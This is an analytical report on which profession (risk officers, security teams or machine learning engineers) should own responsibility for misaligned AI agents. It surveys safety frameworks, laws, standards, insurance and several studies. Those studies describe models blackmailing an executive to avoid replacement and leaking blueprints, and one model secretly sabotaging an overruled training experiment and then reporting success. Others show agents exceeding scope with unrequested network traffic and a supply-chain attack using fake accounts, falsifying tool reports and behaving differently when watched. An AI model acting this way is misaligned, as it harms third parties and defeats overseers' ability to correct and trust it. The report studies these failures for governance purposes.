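Twelve AI companies have published frontier safety frameworks, which set out how they will manage catastrophic risks from their most advanced models. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored all twelve against 65 criteria drawn largely from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The median overall score was 18 percent. Anthropic had the highest, at 34 percent.

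The median score was 0 percent for having a central risk function, meaning a team that coordinates all of a company's AI risk management. The medians for having an executive risk officer and a risk committee of managers were each 0 percent too. Seven of the twelve companies scored zero on internal audit.

The few companies that did name someone chose very different people. Anthropic has a Responsible Scaling Officer, who approves relevant decisions to train or release models. Stelling and colleagues could not tell whether this officer makes the decisions or checks decisions that others make. Microsoft gives the authority to designated senior executives. At Cohere, the chief executive delegates it to the chief scientist. G42, a technology company in Abu Dhabi, has a board made up of two responsible-AI officials, the head of technology risk, and the general counsel. OpenAI has a Safety Advisory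 Group, which reviews evidence about a model's capabilities and makes recommendations to the company's leaders.

Most frameworks are more specific about how the company will decide than about who will oversee the decision. Ten of the twelve scored at least 50 percent for their rules on when to go ahead with a model. The frameworks' plans for reducing risks were weakest on the subject closest to misalignment, measures that would show a company can keep control of a highly capable model. The median score for these measures was 6 percent.

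A zero means only that the framework leaves something out. The company may still have it. Amazon presumably has plenty of auditors, whatever its AI framework omits. The benchmark is also demanding, since it comes from industries that have had decades to settle who does what. But companies use these frameworks to explain themselves to outsiders, and an outsider couldn't tell from most of them whom to contact about a misaligned model. The scores describe the versions that existed in 2025. Companies revise these documents often, and some now have legal obligations to meet.

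### What the law requires

The European Union's AI Act comes closest to regulating the companies that buy AI. A deployer of a high-risk system, such as one that screens job applicants or rates people's creditworthiness, must assign human oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. It must also monitor the system, report serious incidents and keep any logs it controls for at least six months. The act does not specify whether the person in charge should be an engineer, a lawyer or the head of personnel.

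These duties were due to apply from August 2, 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them, to December 2027 at the latest for uses such as hiring and to August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. They would probably not apply to the distributor in any case, because merging duplicate customer records is not on the act's list of high-risk uses.

The act puts separate obligations on developers of the most capable general-purpose models. Stelling and colleagues explain that developers can show they comply by signing a code of practice, which requires them to give the EU's AI Office a safety framework. The code, published in July 2025, specifies who should do what more fully than any of the other rules discussed here. One of its commitments is to allocate responsibility for systemic risks. Those risks include loss of control over a model, and the code lists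 misalignment as one of its possible sources.

The code splits the work into four parts and suggests posts that would be suitable for each:

| Part of the work | Examples in the code |
|---|---|
| Oversight | A risk or audit committee of the board |
| Ownership | Head of research or head of product |
| Support and monitoring | Chief risk officer, or a vice president for the safety framework |
| Assurance | Chief audit executive or head of internal audit |

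Under the code, the executive in charge of support and monitoring must not also run the research or product work that creates the risk. This follows the three lines model, which separates running an activity from overseeing its risks and auditing both. In Abbott's terms, this is a settlement by division of labor, in which engineering leaders own the risk and risk officers oversee them. Security chiefs are not among the examples for these four roles, although the code has a separate commitment on security. The code has not given any profession exclusive rights to this work, because the posts are only examples and the code covers only the companies that sign it.

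California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large frontier developers to publish their frameworks and follow them. Stelling and colleagues note that the frameworks must also cover models that a developer uses internally, and that a developer can be fined up to $1 million per violation of its own framework. Some of the law's provisions deal with misalignment without naming it. Developers must address the risk that a model they use internally will circumvent their oversight, and they must report certain cases in which a model deceives them to get around controls.

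SB 53 also gives special protection from retaliation to employees who are "responsible for assessing, managing, or addressing" the risk of such incidents. The law defines this group by their duties rather than their training or department, so an engineer, a security analyst and a risk officer could all qualify, or none of them, depending on how the developer divided the work. A developer that never assigned the job to anyone might have few employees who could be sure of this protection.

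New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027. It will require large developers to publish safety frameworks and report critical safety incidents within 72 hours, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). The version the legislature passed in June 2025 required developers to make "senior personnel" responsible for compliance, again without specifying what kind of personnel. Illinois's SB 315 is the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, starting in 2028, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026).

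The Illinois audits could matter more to the professions than the reporting rules, because developers must pay outsiders to do the audits. Accounting firms know how to audit, security assessors know how to test controls, and research groups that run evaluations know the most about the models. Whichever group does the first audits will have a chance to shape what an audit of an AI developer covers. If accounting firms do them, for instance, auditors may spend more time checking that a developer followed its framework than testing whether its models behave as intended.

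All three state laws apply to developers of frontier models, not to the companies that buy them. Better supervision of its supplier might benefit the distributor, but none of these laws gives the distributor a reason to appoint anyone.

### Standards and certificates

Companies that these laws don't cover can follow a voluntary standard. ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard published in 2023, describes a management system for AI that outside assessors can certify. It requires top management to assign responsibilities and make sure people know about them, and its list of controls includes a way for staff to report concerns. The AI Risk Management Framework, published the same year by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, tells companies to document who does what and says that executive leaders should take responsibility for decisions about AI risk. It recommends teams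 with a mix of disciplines, but a company could meet either standard with almost anyone in charge.

Professional associations now offer certificates for work that the standards don't assign to a particular profession. The IAPP's certificate for AI governance professionals is open to anyone who passes the exam. ISACA, an association for people who audit and secure computer systems, offers one certificate in AI audit and another in AI security management. Candidates for the security certificate must already hold one of two established security qualifications, and candidates for the audit certificate need a recognized audit or accounting qualification. An engineer who has spent years studying AI misalignment would have to qualify as an auditor or a security manager before being eligible for either ISACA certificate.

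These entry rules treat AI as a specialty within an existing profession, which is how an established profession would try to keep newcomers out. The IAPP has more readily described AI governance as a profession in its own right. Its report, IAPP (2025), examines the people, skills, training and tools that such a profession would need. But the IAPP is also recruiting from its existing membership. In its salary survey, 68 percent of privacy professionals said they had taken on AI governance work.

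No association has a clear lead, which is a problem for all of them if Abbott is right that a profession needs a single recognizable association to press its claims in law and in public. IAPP (2025) asked which functions had gained or would gain responsibility for AI governance. Privacy came first with 57 percent, followed by legal with 55 percent, security with 53 percent and IT with 52 percent. None of the laws described above requires these certificates, so their value depends on whether employers ask for them.

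### Insurance

Insurers could force organizations to decide which profession owns this risk. Hinton writes that Beazley has confirmed that its cyber policies and its liability policies for technology companies cover AI. QBE has capped what it will pay for "LLM-jacking", in which criminals use stolen keys to run AI at the victim's expense. Stealing a key is a familiar crime that leaves the victim with a bill, and security teams already know how to prevent it. Such terms are harder to apply to an agent that uses a valid password to destroy its own company's records, because nobody broke in.

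An insurer would learn who was in charge of such an agent only by asking. The IANS survey did not cover whether insurers ask this when they sell or renew a policy, and Hinton points out that an application form captures only what the applicant knows and declares. If insurers began asking for the name of the person responsible for an agent's behavior, and charged more when no one was named, companies like the distributor would have a financial reason to name someone. Their answer would depend heavily on the wording, because a company would turn to its security team if asked who controls the agent's access and to its engineers if asked who tests the agent's behavior.

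## What is the security team's claim?

Security teams have long dealt with insider threats, people who do harm using access their employer gave them, and the category can include AI. *Misaligned AI as a New Insider Risk* (Pistillo, Stix and colleagues, 2026) reduces the usual American definitions to two elements: an insider has authorized access and does something damaging, whether deliberately or not. An AI agent that is given a database password and deletes customer records meets both. The security team doesn't have to establish what the model "knew", which is the hard part of applying Shah and colleagues' classification.

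All four explanations for the distributor's lost records fit this category. An agent that confused two tables is an unwitting insider, and an agent that gamed the nightly check is an insider with aims of its own. An employee who worded the task to purge some accounts is a traditional insider, and prompt injection resembles an outsider manipulating an employee. The security team could open a case on Monday morning without knowing which had happened. But the remedies conflict, so someone would still have to work out later which explanation was correct. Abbott's warning about defining a subject too abstractly applies here, because a category that covers every explanation doesn't help anyone choose between them.

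Most of the official rules that Pistillo and colleagues reviewed describe an insider as "a person" or as personnel, so existing programs may not cover AI. They want the US government to close this gap by testing models before giving them sensitive access, monitoring them continuously and revoking access when they misbehave. They focus mainly on agencies that handle classified information, and they come from an AI evaluation group and a policy organization, not from corporate security. They call the risk from AI insiders "functionally indistinguishable" from the risk from human ones. That fairly describes the damage, since a deleted database is gone whoever deleted it, but preventing damage by an AI is different from preventing damage by a person.

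### The blackmail experiments

AI researchers did much to popularize the comparison. Anthropic's *Agentic Misalignment*, published in June 2025, was subtitled "How LLMs [large language models] could be insider threats". The researchers put 16 models from several developers in charge of email at fictional companies, where each could read every message and send its own without approval. In one scenario, emails showed that an executive who was about to replace the model was having an affair, which the model could use for blackmail. In another, a supposed competitor asked the model for confidential defense blueprints.

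The researchers varied whether they threatened the model with replacement and whether they gave it a goal, such as serving American interests, that clashed with the company's new strategy. They generally ran each version 100 times per model.

| Pressure on the model | Harmful act | Results |
|---|---|---|
| Replacement and goal conflict | Blackmail | Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash 96%, GPT-4.1 80%, Qwen3-235B 9% |
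| Replacement only | Blackmail | Claude Opus 4 86%, GPT-4.1 about 0% |
| Goal conflict only | Leaking blueprints | Every model at least sometimes, from 4% to 100% |
| Neither | Either | No blackmail, and a single leak by one model |

Direct instructions helped only partly. When the researchers told Claude Opus 4 not to use personal affairs as leverage or to disclose confidential information, its blackmail rate fell from 96 to 37 percent and its leaking rate from 96 to 75 percent.

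A company cannot use these rates to estimate how often its own agent would act against it. Anthropic wrote the scenarios so that the harmful act looked like the only way for the model to achieve its goal, and revised the prompts to make two of its own models misbehave more often. At the time, it knew of no such case in real use. The models may also have behaved differently because the setting was artificial. When the researchers asked Claude Opus 4 to consider whether it was in a test, it resorted to blackmail in 55.1 percent of the runs where it said the situation was real, compared with 6.5 percent of those where it said it was in an evaluation. If those statements are reliable, the study may have understated the problem.

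Some later models no longer behave this way in the same scenarios. *From 8B to Frontier*, an outside extension of the study to 22 models, found rates of 0 or 1 percent for GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5 and three newer Claude models, even when they were told that no human would review their actions. DeepSeek V3.2 still blackmailed in 94 percent of runs and Gemini 3.1 Pro in 95 percent. The low rates may partly reflect models getting better at recognizing tests, since Claude Sonnet 4.6 identified the blackmail scenario as a test. In *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*, Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026) built new scenarios and found new failures, including secret sabotage and help with fraud.

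Anthropic's wording spread beyond the AI industry. The title of a law firm's briefing, DLA Piper's *Agentic misalignment* (2025), includes the phrase "When AI becomes the insider threat." Mrityunjay Gautam, the CISO of the grocery delivery company Instacart, made the same comparison in an interview with Okta, which sells software for managing logins (Rasmussen, in *AI agents are the new insider threat*). But the experiments don't necessarily make misalignment the security team's responsibility. Ten days after Anthropic published them, Radical Compliance's *Oh Boy* (2025) warned "audit and compliance teams" about the same results and presented them as a problem of governance and internal control.

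### Security as a public label

A few months earlier, on February 14, 2025, the UK government had renamed its AI Safety Institute, which tests advanced models, the AI Security Institute. The technology secretary, Peter Kyle, explained the change in a letter to the chair of a parliamentary committee. His examples were chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse, which are all misuse (Kyle, 2025). But in a written statement to Parliament the same day, he also raised the possibility of risks "from the models themselves" (reproduced by Parallel Parliament, 2025).

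People disagreed about how much had changed. UKAuthority's *AI Safety Institute becomes AI Security Institute* reports that the institute's chair, Ian Hogarth, said it had focused on security from the start. In the same article, Michael Birtwhistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, which studies the social effects of AI, objected that the government seemed to be moving away from safety and towards national security. Kyle said the institute's work "won't change", according to TechRadar's *UK renames AI Security Institute, drops "safety" in pivot to cybersecurity*.

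On misalignment, at least, Kyle seems to have been right, because one of the institute's researchers co-wrote Lynch and colleagues' 2026 study. In Abbott's terms, the renaming was a claim in the arena of public opinion that stretched the word "security" to include misalignment. But it did not give the work to the people who run corporate security teams, and Hogarth described the institute's own staff as scientists who evaluate serious risks.

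Cybersecurity agencies have since laid claim to misalignment more directly. In May 2026, six agencies from five countries issued joint guidance on AI agents, *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (Australian Signals Directorate, 2026). The American agency CISA, one of the six, listed "emergent behaviors" among the new cybersecurity risks in its announcement (CISA, 2026).

That August, ABC News reported that an AI assistant had changed an Australian gym's booking system without approval to reserve classes outside the permitted period. It had also removed another customer from a waiting list. Australian Signals Directorate (2026) presented the incident as an example of the "goal misalignment" risks in its guidance. A machine learning engineer would probably see the incident as related to reward hacking, because the assistant pursued its user's request in a way the user had not approved.

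### Personnel security for machines

In the joint guidance, the agencies also warn that governance mechanisms designed for humans "do not always translate effectively" to agents (quoted in ITPro's *Five Eyes agencies sound alarm over risky agentic AI deployments*).

*I'm Sorry Dave* (Martin and Mercer, 2025) is the most detailed attempt to work out which security methods apply to AI. Paul Martin is a former director of security for the UK Parliament, and Sarah Mercer studies AI and national security at the Alan Turing Institute. They start from personnel security, which involves vetting employees and watching for signs of trouble after they join. In that field, an insider is a person who betrays trust by behaving in potentially harmful ways. Martin and Mercer replace "person" with "entity" and then look for AI equivalents of the usual measures.

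| Measure | For an employee | Closest equivalent for an AI system |
|---|---|---|
| Vetting | Checks on identity, work history and criminal record | Evaluations, and the model card, a document about a model's purpose and test results |
| Least access | Only the systems the job requires | The same |
| Monitoring | Software that flags unusual behavior, and reports from colleagues | Similar software, and other models that check the system's output |
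| Judging motive | Debts, or ties to criminals or hostile groups | Training data, and the values instilled in training |
| Deterrence | Making would-be insiders expect to get caught | Making outsiders expect to get caught if they tamper with the system |

Vetting carries over to AI systems better than one might expect. None of the usual background checks applies directly, but a company can put a model through thousands of tests, far more than a job applicant would tolerate. Martin and Mercer also imagine a body such as the AI Security Institute keeping something like a criminal record for AI systems. However, the results can go out of date. Most known human insiders turned against their employers after joining, and an AI system's behavior may change too, when it meets new data or when well-meaning developers keep editing its instructions. A supplier's update can in effect put a new, unvetted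 model in the old one's place, with the same access.

The principle of least access, which gives users only the permissions their work requires, applies to AI agents almost unchanged. It usually fails with employees because nobody cancels their old permissions when they change roles. Agents can accumulate permissions too, and might do so faster, for instance by telling a manager that they cannot finish a task without them.

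Security staff can apply their monitoring practices to AI, but they would have to work out again what to look for. Martin and Mercer admit that practitioners still struggle to find reliable early signs of trouble in people, despite decades of experience and more than a century of research on human behavior. There is no comparable body of experience or research on AI behavior.

The idea of motive fits AI agents poorly. People normally judge a colleague's trustworthiness partly by whether the colleague means well, but Martin and Mercer find good intentions much less clear-cut in AI than integrity, competence or consistency. They doubt that a misleading answer from a language model shows an intention to deceive, since it may only reflect patterns in the training data or an ambiguous prompt. An investigator may therefore be wrong to ask what the agent stood to gain from deleting 6,000 records.

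Loyalty is no easier to carry over from employees to models. An employee may avoid harming a company because they are attached to it or to the people there. Martin and Mercer's closest equivalent is a prompt telling the model that it is a happy employee who is loyal to its employer, which they suggest might make some models more trustworthy. Anthropic's results with direct instructions suggest that a company shouldn't rely on such a prompt.

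Deterrence is more complicated because a model has no career or freedom to lose, and Martin and Mercer aim deterrence at outsiders instead. But some models do behave differently when told that someone is watching. In *From 8B to Frontier*, GPT-4.1 blackmailed in 71 percent of runs when its instructions mentioned that a compliance team would review its actions, and 24 percentage points more often when the instructions stated that nobody would. For DeepSeek V3.2, the difference was only four points. As the study acknowledges, a model may treat the mention of a compliance team as a hint to behave well, which would make it a weak instruction rather than a deterrent.

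Martin and Mercer want their profession, personnel security, to share the work with AI experts, perhaps in a new specialty called "insider security". They describe personnel security as immature and somewhat neglected compared with cybersecurity, with many practices that rest on little evidence. Its practitioners mostly weren't thinking about AI insiders, and AI experts mostly weren't thinking about insider risk.

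### What the firewall caught

The security team has a practical advantage because it already monitors the company's systems. It collects telemetry, the records that systems produce automatically, such as network and access logs. Many large companies send these records to a security operations center, where analysts work around the clock and can often suspend an account without first asking the department that uses it. Engineers can also revoke an agent's passwords, but something has to prompt them to check the agent first.

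Security logs can also be harder for an agent to tamper with if it has no permission to edit them. *Holding Agents Accountable with Verifiable Agent Insurance* (Hua, Tsuchiya and colleagues, 2026) cites an investigation of a breach by OpenAI's agents, in which agents had altered what their tools reported in about 7 percent of the transcripts reviewed. A fast response helps less when the damage is immediate. The agent at PocketOS deleted the database and its backups in nine seconds.

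The best evidence for this advantage comes from ROME, an agent that a team at the Chinese technology company Alibaba trained to carry out software tasks. *Let It Flow* (2025), the team's paper, describes how Alibaba Cloud's managed firewall flagged a burst of security violations from the training servers early one morning. The alerts included attempts to reach internal systems and traffic that looked like cryptocurrency mining. The team at first suspected a configuration mistake or an intruder.

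The violations recurred across several training runs, with no obvious timing pattern. The developers compared the firewall alert times with their training records and found that the traffic coincided with episodes in which ROME was using tools and running code. The actions behind the traffic were neither requested in ROME's tasks nor needed to complete them. The developers write that the first signal came "not from training curves but from production-grade security telemetry".

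This incident shows the value of the security profession's tools more than it supports the profession's claim to the whole job. The developers' account doesn't mention a separate security team. A firewall raised the alarm, the developers investigated, and the explanations a security analyst would try first were wrong. Only the training records connected the traffic to the agent. To fix the problem, the developers built test tasks with hidden opportunities to break the rules and trained the model on examples of handling such tasks safely. In Abbott's terms, engineers made the diagnosis, partly from security telemetry, and carried out the treatment.

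The ROME incident is a single case, reported by the people who built the agent. A firewall was unusually well suited to detecting it because ROME broke rules about network traffic. A company that had bought the agent could have compared the firewall's alerts only with its own log of the agent's commands, if it kept one.

### Harm within an agent's permissions

The distributor's agent would probably not have set off any such alarm. It used its own account to delete records from a table it was allowed to edit, during a job it was supposed to do. Security teams have the same difficulty with human insiders, whose activity often looks like normal work. *Rising From the Ashes* (2026) explains that telling malicious behavior from merely unusual behavior requires knowing a person's role, current task and data, and that detection systems produce far more false alarms than analysts can review.

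One of Lynch and colleagues' simulations shows that an agent may need to break very little to undermine its assigned work. Gemini 3.1 Pro was running a training experiment at a fictional AI lab after its objections to the experiment had been overruled. In 11 of 20 runs, it secretly changed the work while presenting it as legitimate. In one of those 11, it swapped an important input so that the experiment would do nothing, then reported that the job had succeeded. The logs looked normal, and the project lead found out only by asking directly whether the run had used the approved settings. Another model, Kimi K2.6, made a secret change in one of 20 runs, and the other ten models made none in a combined 200 runs.

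The researchers were looking for failures, and Gemini remarked in 12 of its 20 runs that the situation might be a test, so 11 in 20 is not an estimate for real laboratories. Still, an analyst looking for stolen passwords or forbidden connections would have found little, because the system let the agent edit the files and the edit was harmful only because of its purpose.

Better records would help with some of these cases. Hua and colleagues built a system that compensates users when an agent breaks a promise, such as never to delete anything without permission. It checked records of the agent's actions and caught at least one violation in 63.6 percent of the runs that contained any. That rose to 79.8 percent when the agent's software also recorded explicitly what the user had authorized. But the system can check only rules that someone has written precisely enough for a program to test. The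 distributor had no rule against deleting genuine customers, presumably because nobody had imagined an agent would do it.

Security professionals reply, with good reason, that an agent able to do this much harm within its permissions has too many permissions. More than 30 CISOs met weekly in 2026 to work out guidance on agents (Damore, 2026, *CISOs Build Practical Playbook for Governing Agentic AI*). The resulting *Agentic AI Executive Reporting Toolkit* (CyberRisk Alliance, 2026) tells CISOs to "treat agents as identities, not tools". Every agent should have an owner, permissions and logs, much as an employee's account does, and agents with more autonomy need stricter approval, closer monitoring and better ways to undo their actions. The Frontier Model Forum discusses going further by giving an agent permissions for a single task and revoking them as soon as the task is finished.

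Under such rules, the distributor's agent might have been able to mark duplicates but not delete them, or it might have had to stop after 50 deletions until someone approved more. The security team could have set these limits without understanding the model at all.

Controls that make an agent keep asking for permission reduce the work it saves. The Frontier Model Forum also worries that people may click through requests for approval without reading them. It concedes that monitoring built around human actions may not be enough for agents that work for longer and through other agents. In its brief, which concentrates on attacks, the Forum says only that the same measures "may also be relevant" when an agent misinterprets a harmless request. Investigating such cases is also new to most security teams. ASIS International's *3 Non Negotiables CISOs Agentic Era*, an article for security professionals,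 says that almost no one has a mature playbook for incidents involving agents.

CyberRisk Alliance lists "How do we know agents are behaving as intended?" as a question executives should be able to answer. Its 90-day plan covers an inventory of AI systems, access standards, logging, pilot projects and an incident rehearsal, but it doesn't include evaluating what a model tends to do under pressure. A pilot might reveal a bad tendency if one of the agent's tasks happened to trigger it.

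The distributor could follow the whole plan and remove its agent's permission to delete. That might be enough if the agent had only confused two tables. But if training had taught it to pass checks by any available route, it might next merge the records of two different customers who share a surname. The security team would see an account doing something it has permission to do, and would have no reason to open a case.

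## What is the machine learning engineers' claim?

Engineers judge an agent by whether it does what they intended, so they can find fault with one that breaks no access rule. If the distributor's agent merges the records of two customers who share a surname, an engineer sees a defect, regardless of the agent's permissions.

When engineers find a defect, they reproduce the failure, change one thing at a time until they find the cause, repair it and run the test again. In Abbott's terms, evaluation provides the diagnosis, and the treatment is training, prompting or redesign. Training changes the model's tendencies, prompting changes its instructions, and redesign changes what surrounds the model. The distributor's engineer could, for example, rewrite the nightly check so that it fails whenever genuine customers disappear.

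The routine works less well on models than on ordinary software. A fault in an ordinary program is usually in code that someone can find and correct, but a model's tendency to delete whatever blocks a check isn't written in any line of code. Engineers can learn when the model tends to do this and make it less common, but they cannot be sure that a repair will hold in situations they didn't test.

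### Who can repair a model

Alignment researchers, who study why models act against people's intentions, mostly work for AI developers or specialized institutes. Those at developers can retrain a model, while engineers at a company that buys it can usually change only its prompts, its tools and their own tests.

Developers often start with the same fixes as their customers. When Anthropic assessed its model Claude Mythos 5 before release, it found that some areas of child safety needed improvement. It largely addressed them by rewriting the system prompt, the standing instructions the model receives on Anthropic's own chat site, and was working on training changes for later models. A company that builds its own agent on the model writes its own system prompt, so it wouldn't get Anthropic's prompt fix and would have to wait for a model with the training changes.

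Developers can also search far more records. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude models broke into real computer systems during hacking tests. Testers had told the models that they were in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had given them access. Anthropic found three of the cases by scanning about 141,000 transcripts. It missed a batch of transcripts and discovered the fourth case only after it began assembling records for METR, an outside group that evaluates AI models. It then searched about 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as serious.

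The distributor could search only its own agent's logs. It might run the agent for years without seeing a failure this rare, and it could not find out whether other customers had seen one.

### Replaying an incident

On July 28, 2026, the security team at the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) noticed unusual data transfers leaving its research systems during a routine test, according to UK AISI's *Incident Report*. To measure how well AI models could hack, the institute had given Mythos 5 a "capture the flag" challenge, in which the model had to break into a simulated network and retrieve a piece of data. Testers had deliberately left internet access on and Anthropic's cyber safeguards off. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in nine of 43 runs, the model took actions beyond the scope of the test that affected real people and organizations.

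In the worst run, Mythos 5 attempted a supply-chain attack, which means planting malicious code in software that the real target might install. It submitted the code to a project run by a programmer who had nothing to do with the test, and created fake accounts to pressure the programmer into accepting it. No real-world harm resulted, according to UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026).

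Security staff noticed this incident first, as a firewall had first caught ROME, but they could not explain it from their records. Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026) reported that in August the institute's researchers were still unsure when the agent had understood it was acting in the real world. The model had called the people it targeted "personas". Clearer information should have stopped the model if it attacked because it took the programmer for a character in the exercise, but the institute needed a different remedy if it would have attacked anyway.

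In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues at the institute (2026) tested this by replaying the incident. A model can process only a limited amount of text at once, so an agent on a long task periodically replaces the record of its work with a summary. The researchers took the summary from just before Mythos 5 submitted the malicious code and added up to 16 pieces of information suggesting or stating that the programmer was a real person outside the test and that the internet was real. They then let the model continue for up to 50 turns while a simulator made up the responses, so that nothing reached the internet. They also asked the model directly about the programmer and the rules.

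After about four additions, Mythos 5 usually answered that an attack would be harmful and out of scope. But it kept attacking in all 25 runs that included all 16 additions. When the researchers also inserted a section stating "DO NOT ATTACK", it still attacked in three of 25 runs.

A simple lack of information therefore doesn't explain the attack. The prohibition had a much larger effect than the facts, which is useful to know when writing instructions for an agent, but three attacks in 25 is still far too many. Järviniemi and colleagues point out that such limits would normally appear in the system prompt or the user's request. A model might give them more weight there.

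The researchers then listed 15 kinds of argument in the model's justifications that they judged clearly invalid, all of which favored the conclusion that the programmer was simulated. The most common, found in 90 percent of responses, relied on a file of instructions for AI coding assistants in the programmer's project. Mythos 5 treated the file as bait, but many human programmers keep one. The model also cited the year 2026 as evidence that its surroundings were artificial.

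Mythos 5 used such arguments more often than less capable Anthropic models did, so poor reasoning ability probably doesn't explain them. When the researchers asked it after every turn whether the programmer was simulated, it said yes more often as the task went on, without evidence to support the change. Järviniemi and colleagues think this points to "motivated reasoning", in which a model reaches whatever conclusion lets it continue with its task.

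They suspect that training rewarded this habit, because a model that rationalizes bypassing obstacles finishes more tasks. To test this, they would need training details that Anthropic has and they do not. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) gives a similar explanation, attributing this incident and the company's earlier ones to a failure of operational security and two alignment problems: motivated reasoning and a willingness to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task.

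Under that diagnosis, both professions have a role: security staff can block internet access, and alignment researchers can work on the model's tendencies. UK AISI split its response the same way, and it insists that test environments must prevent harm however the model behaves.

An engineer at the distributor could try a small version of the replay. The main finding depended on the model's actions and its answers to questions, which a customer can observe. The engineer could take the agent's record from just before the deletion, add a note that the blocked entries are genuine customers, and see whether the agent still deletes them. But the engineer usually wouldn't have the model's full reasoning, which the researchers call crucial to understanding the incident.

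### How common is the behavior?

Because a replay explains only one incident, the institute built 100 simulated hacking challenges to test whether the behavior was more general. Each challenge had a stated target, and the institute recorded how often models attacked someone else. The table shows how often each model tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider and, when it didn't, the main reason that appeared in its reasoning.

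| Model | Developer | Tried to deliver malicious code | Main reason for stopping |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | Anthropic | 60% | Practical barriers |
| GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI | 32% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 4.8 | Anthropic | 8% | Practical barriers |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | OpenAI | 7% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 5 | Anthropic | 1% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Mythos 5.1 | Anthropic | 0.3% | Out of scope or harmful |
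| Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 0% | Out of scope or harmful |
| GPT-5.5 | OpenAI | 0% | Practical barriers |

Why a model doesn't attack matters as much as how often it does. GPT-5.5 and Opus 5.5 both scored zero, but GPT-5.5 mostly stopped because it expected the attack to fail, so a company that gave it better tools might get a different result. Access logs would not show this difference because they would contain no attack from either model.

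The results also show that an evaluation depends heavily on its scenarios, and that an overall rating can hide a serious weakness in one kind of task. In its tests before release, Anthropic had rated Mythos 5's behavior as roughly comparable to Opus 4.8's, yet in these challenges Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code more than seven times as often. The true gap may be smaller, because Opus 4.8 reached its text limit in 153 of its 200 runs and might have attacked more if it could have continued.

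### Models that suspect a test

Newer Anthropic models did much better than Mythos 5, but they also suspected much more often that someone was testing their alignment, which weakens the evidence that engineers can repair this defect. Mythos 5 raised that possibility in only 2 percent of its runs. Järviniemi and colleagues say they cannot confidently attribute the improvement to better alignment rather than to this suspicion. According to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), the institute and Anthropic disagree about whether the improvement came from improved training or from awareness of being evaluated.

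A model that suspects its environment is fake may also take risks it would otherwise avoid, which makes it look worse than it is. GPT-6 Astra stated in 89 percent of runs that its tool results were fabricated, so the researchers left it out of their main analysis of the replays. They still don't think evaluators should excuse bad behavior on these grounds, because models sometimes make the same claim in real use. OpenAI found such claims in 0.76 percent of its internal traffic.

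A test that finds no misbehavior is hard to interpret even when the model does not detect that it is being tested. In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, Souly, Kirk and colleagues tested whether four advanced models would sabotage safety research while working as coding assistants in an AI lab. They found no confirmed sabotage, although two of the models frequently refused to help. UK AISI cautions that its current methods might miss sabotage by a sophisticated model that would attempt it only when confident of succeeding.

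Some failures appear only when a model is used for ordinary work. Before letting staff use Claude Mythos Preview as an agent, Anthropic held a 24-hour testing period in which alignment, interpretability and security specialists ran about a dozen assessments in parallel. According to *Section 4a*, a summary of Anthropic's findings, the specialists found no evidence of coherent misaligned goals. They also missed the most concerning behaviors, which Anthropic discovered later by monitoring the model's internal use.

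Motivated reasoning could weaken that kind of monitoring too. Anthropic uses an automated monitor to review what its models have done. Järviniemi and colleagues cite Anthropic's conclusion that the monitor would probably have missed Mythos 5's behavior in one of the company's earlier incidents, because the model's reasoning made its actions look justified. A security log would have recorded the connection to an outside system regardless of the model's reasoning.

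### When builders grade their own work

At an AI developer, the people best able to find a defect in a model work for the company that wants to release it. Even if they are honest, they may interpret a doubtful result favorably, particularly when a launch depends on it. The distributor has the same problem on a smaller scale, because the engineer investigating the deletion may have recommended the agent.

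Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, is an unusually full example of a company assessing its own models. It argues that catastrophic harm from misalignment is unlikely, partly because the models are unlikely to have strong hidden capabilities, known misalignment should do little harm, and severe unnoticed misalignment is very unlikely. It lists weak points in its argument, including the possibility that models recognize tests more often than Anthropic believes. It also includes a review by Claude, which is not an independent party. The blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) notes that Anthropic raised its rating of the risk from "very low" to "low".

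Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) published METR's judgment in October, in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. They agreed, as a best guess, that the risk was low, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited. They gave less credit to Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. Based on examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version, they also thought its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

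This is a serious criticism of the engineers' claim. If the models were safe mostly because they could not do much damage, their safety is little evidence that engineers can find and repair misalignment, and it will not last as models improve.

METR's review was also limited, since it relied solely on Anthropic's internal version of the report, and METR described it as relatively lightweight. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review but redacted nothing, and METR changed none of its conclusions while Anthropic reviewed it.

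METR had much more access for two November reviews of a different risk, AI systems speeding up AI research. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk was low but found it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to keep it from other AI developers. That reason is plausible, but readers have to trust METR's summary of evidence they cannot see. Outside evaluators reduce the conflict of interest but don't remove it, which is one argument for the independent oversight that risk officers offer.

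### Ownership inside an engineering team

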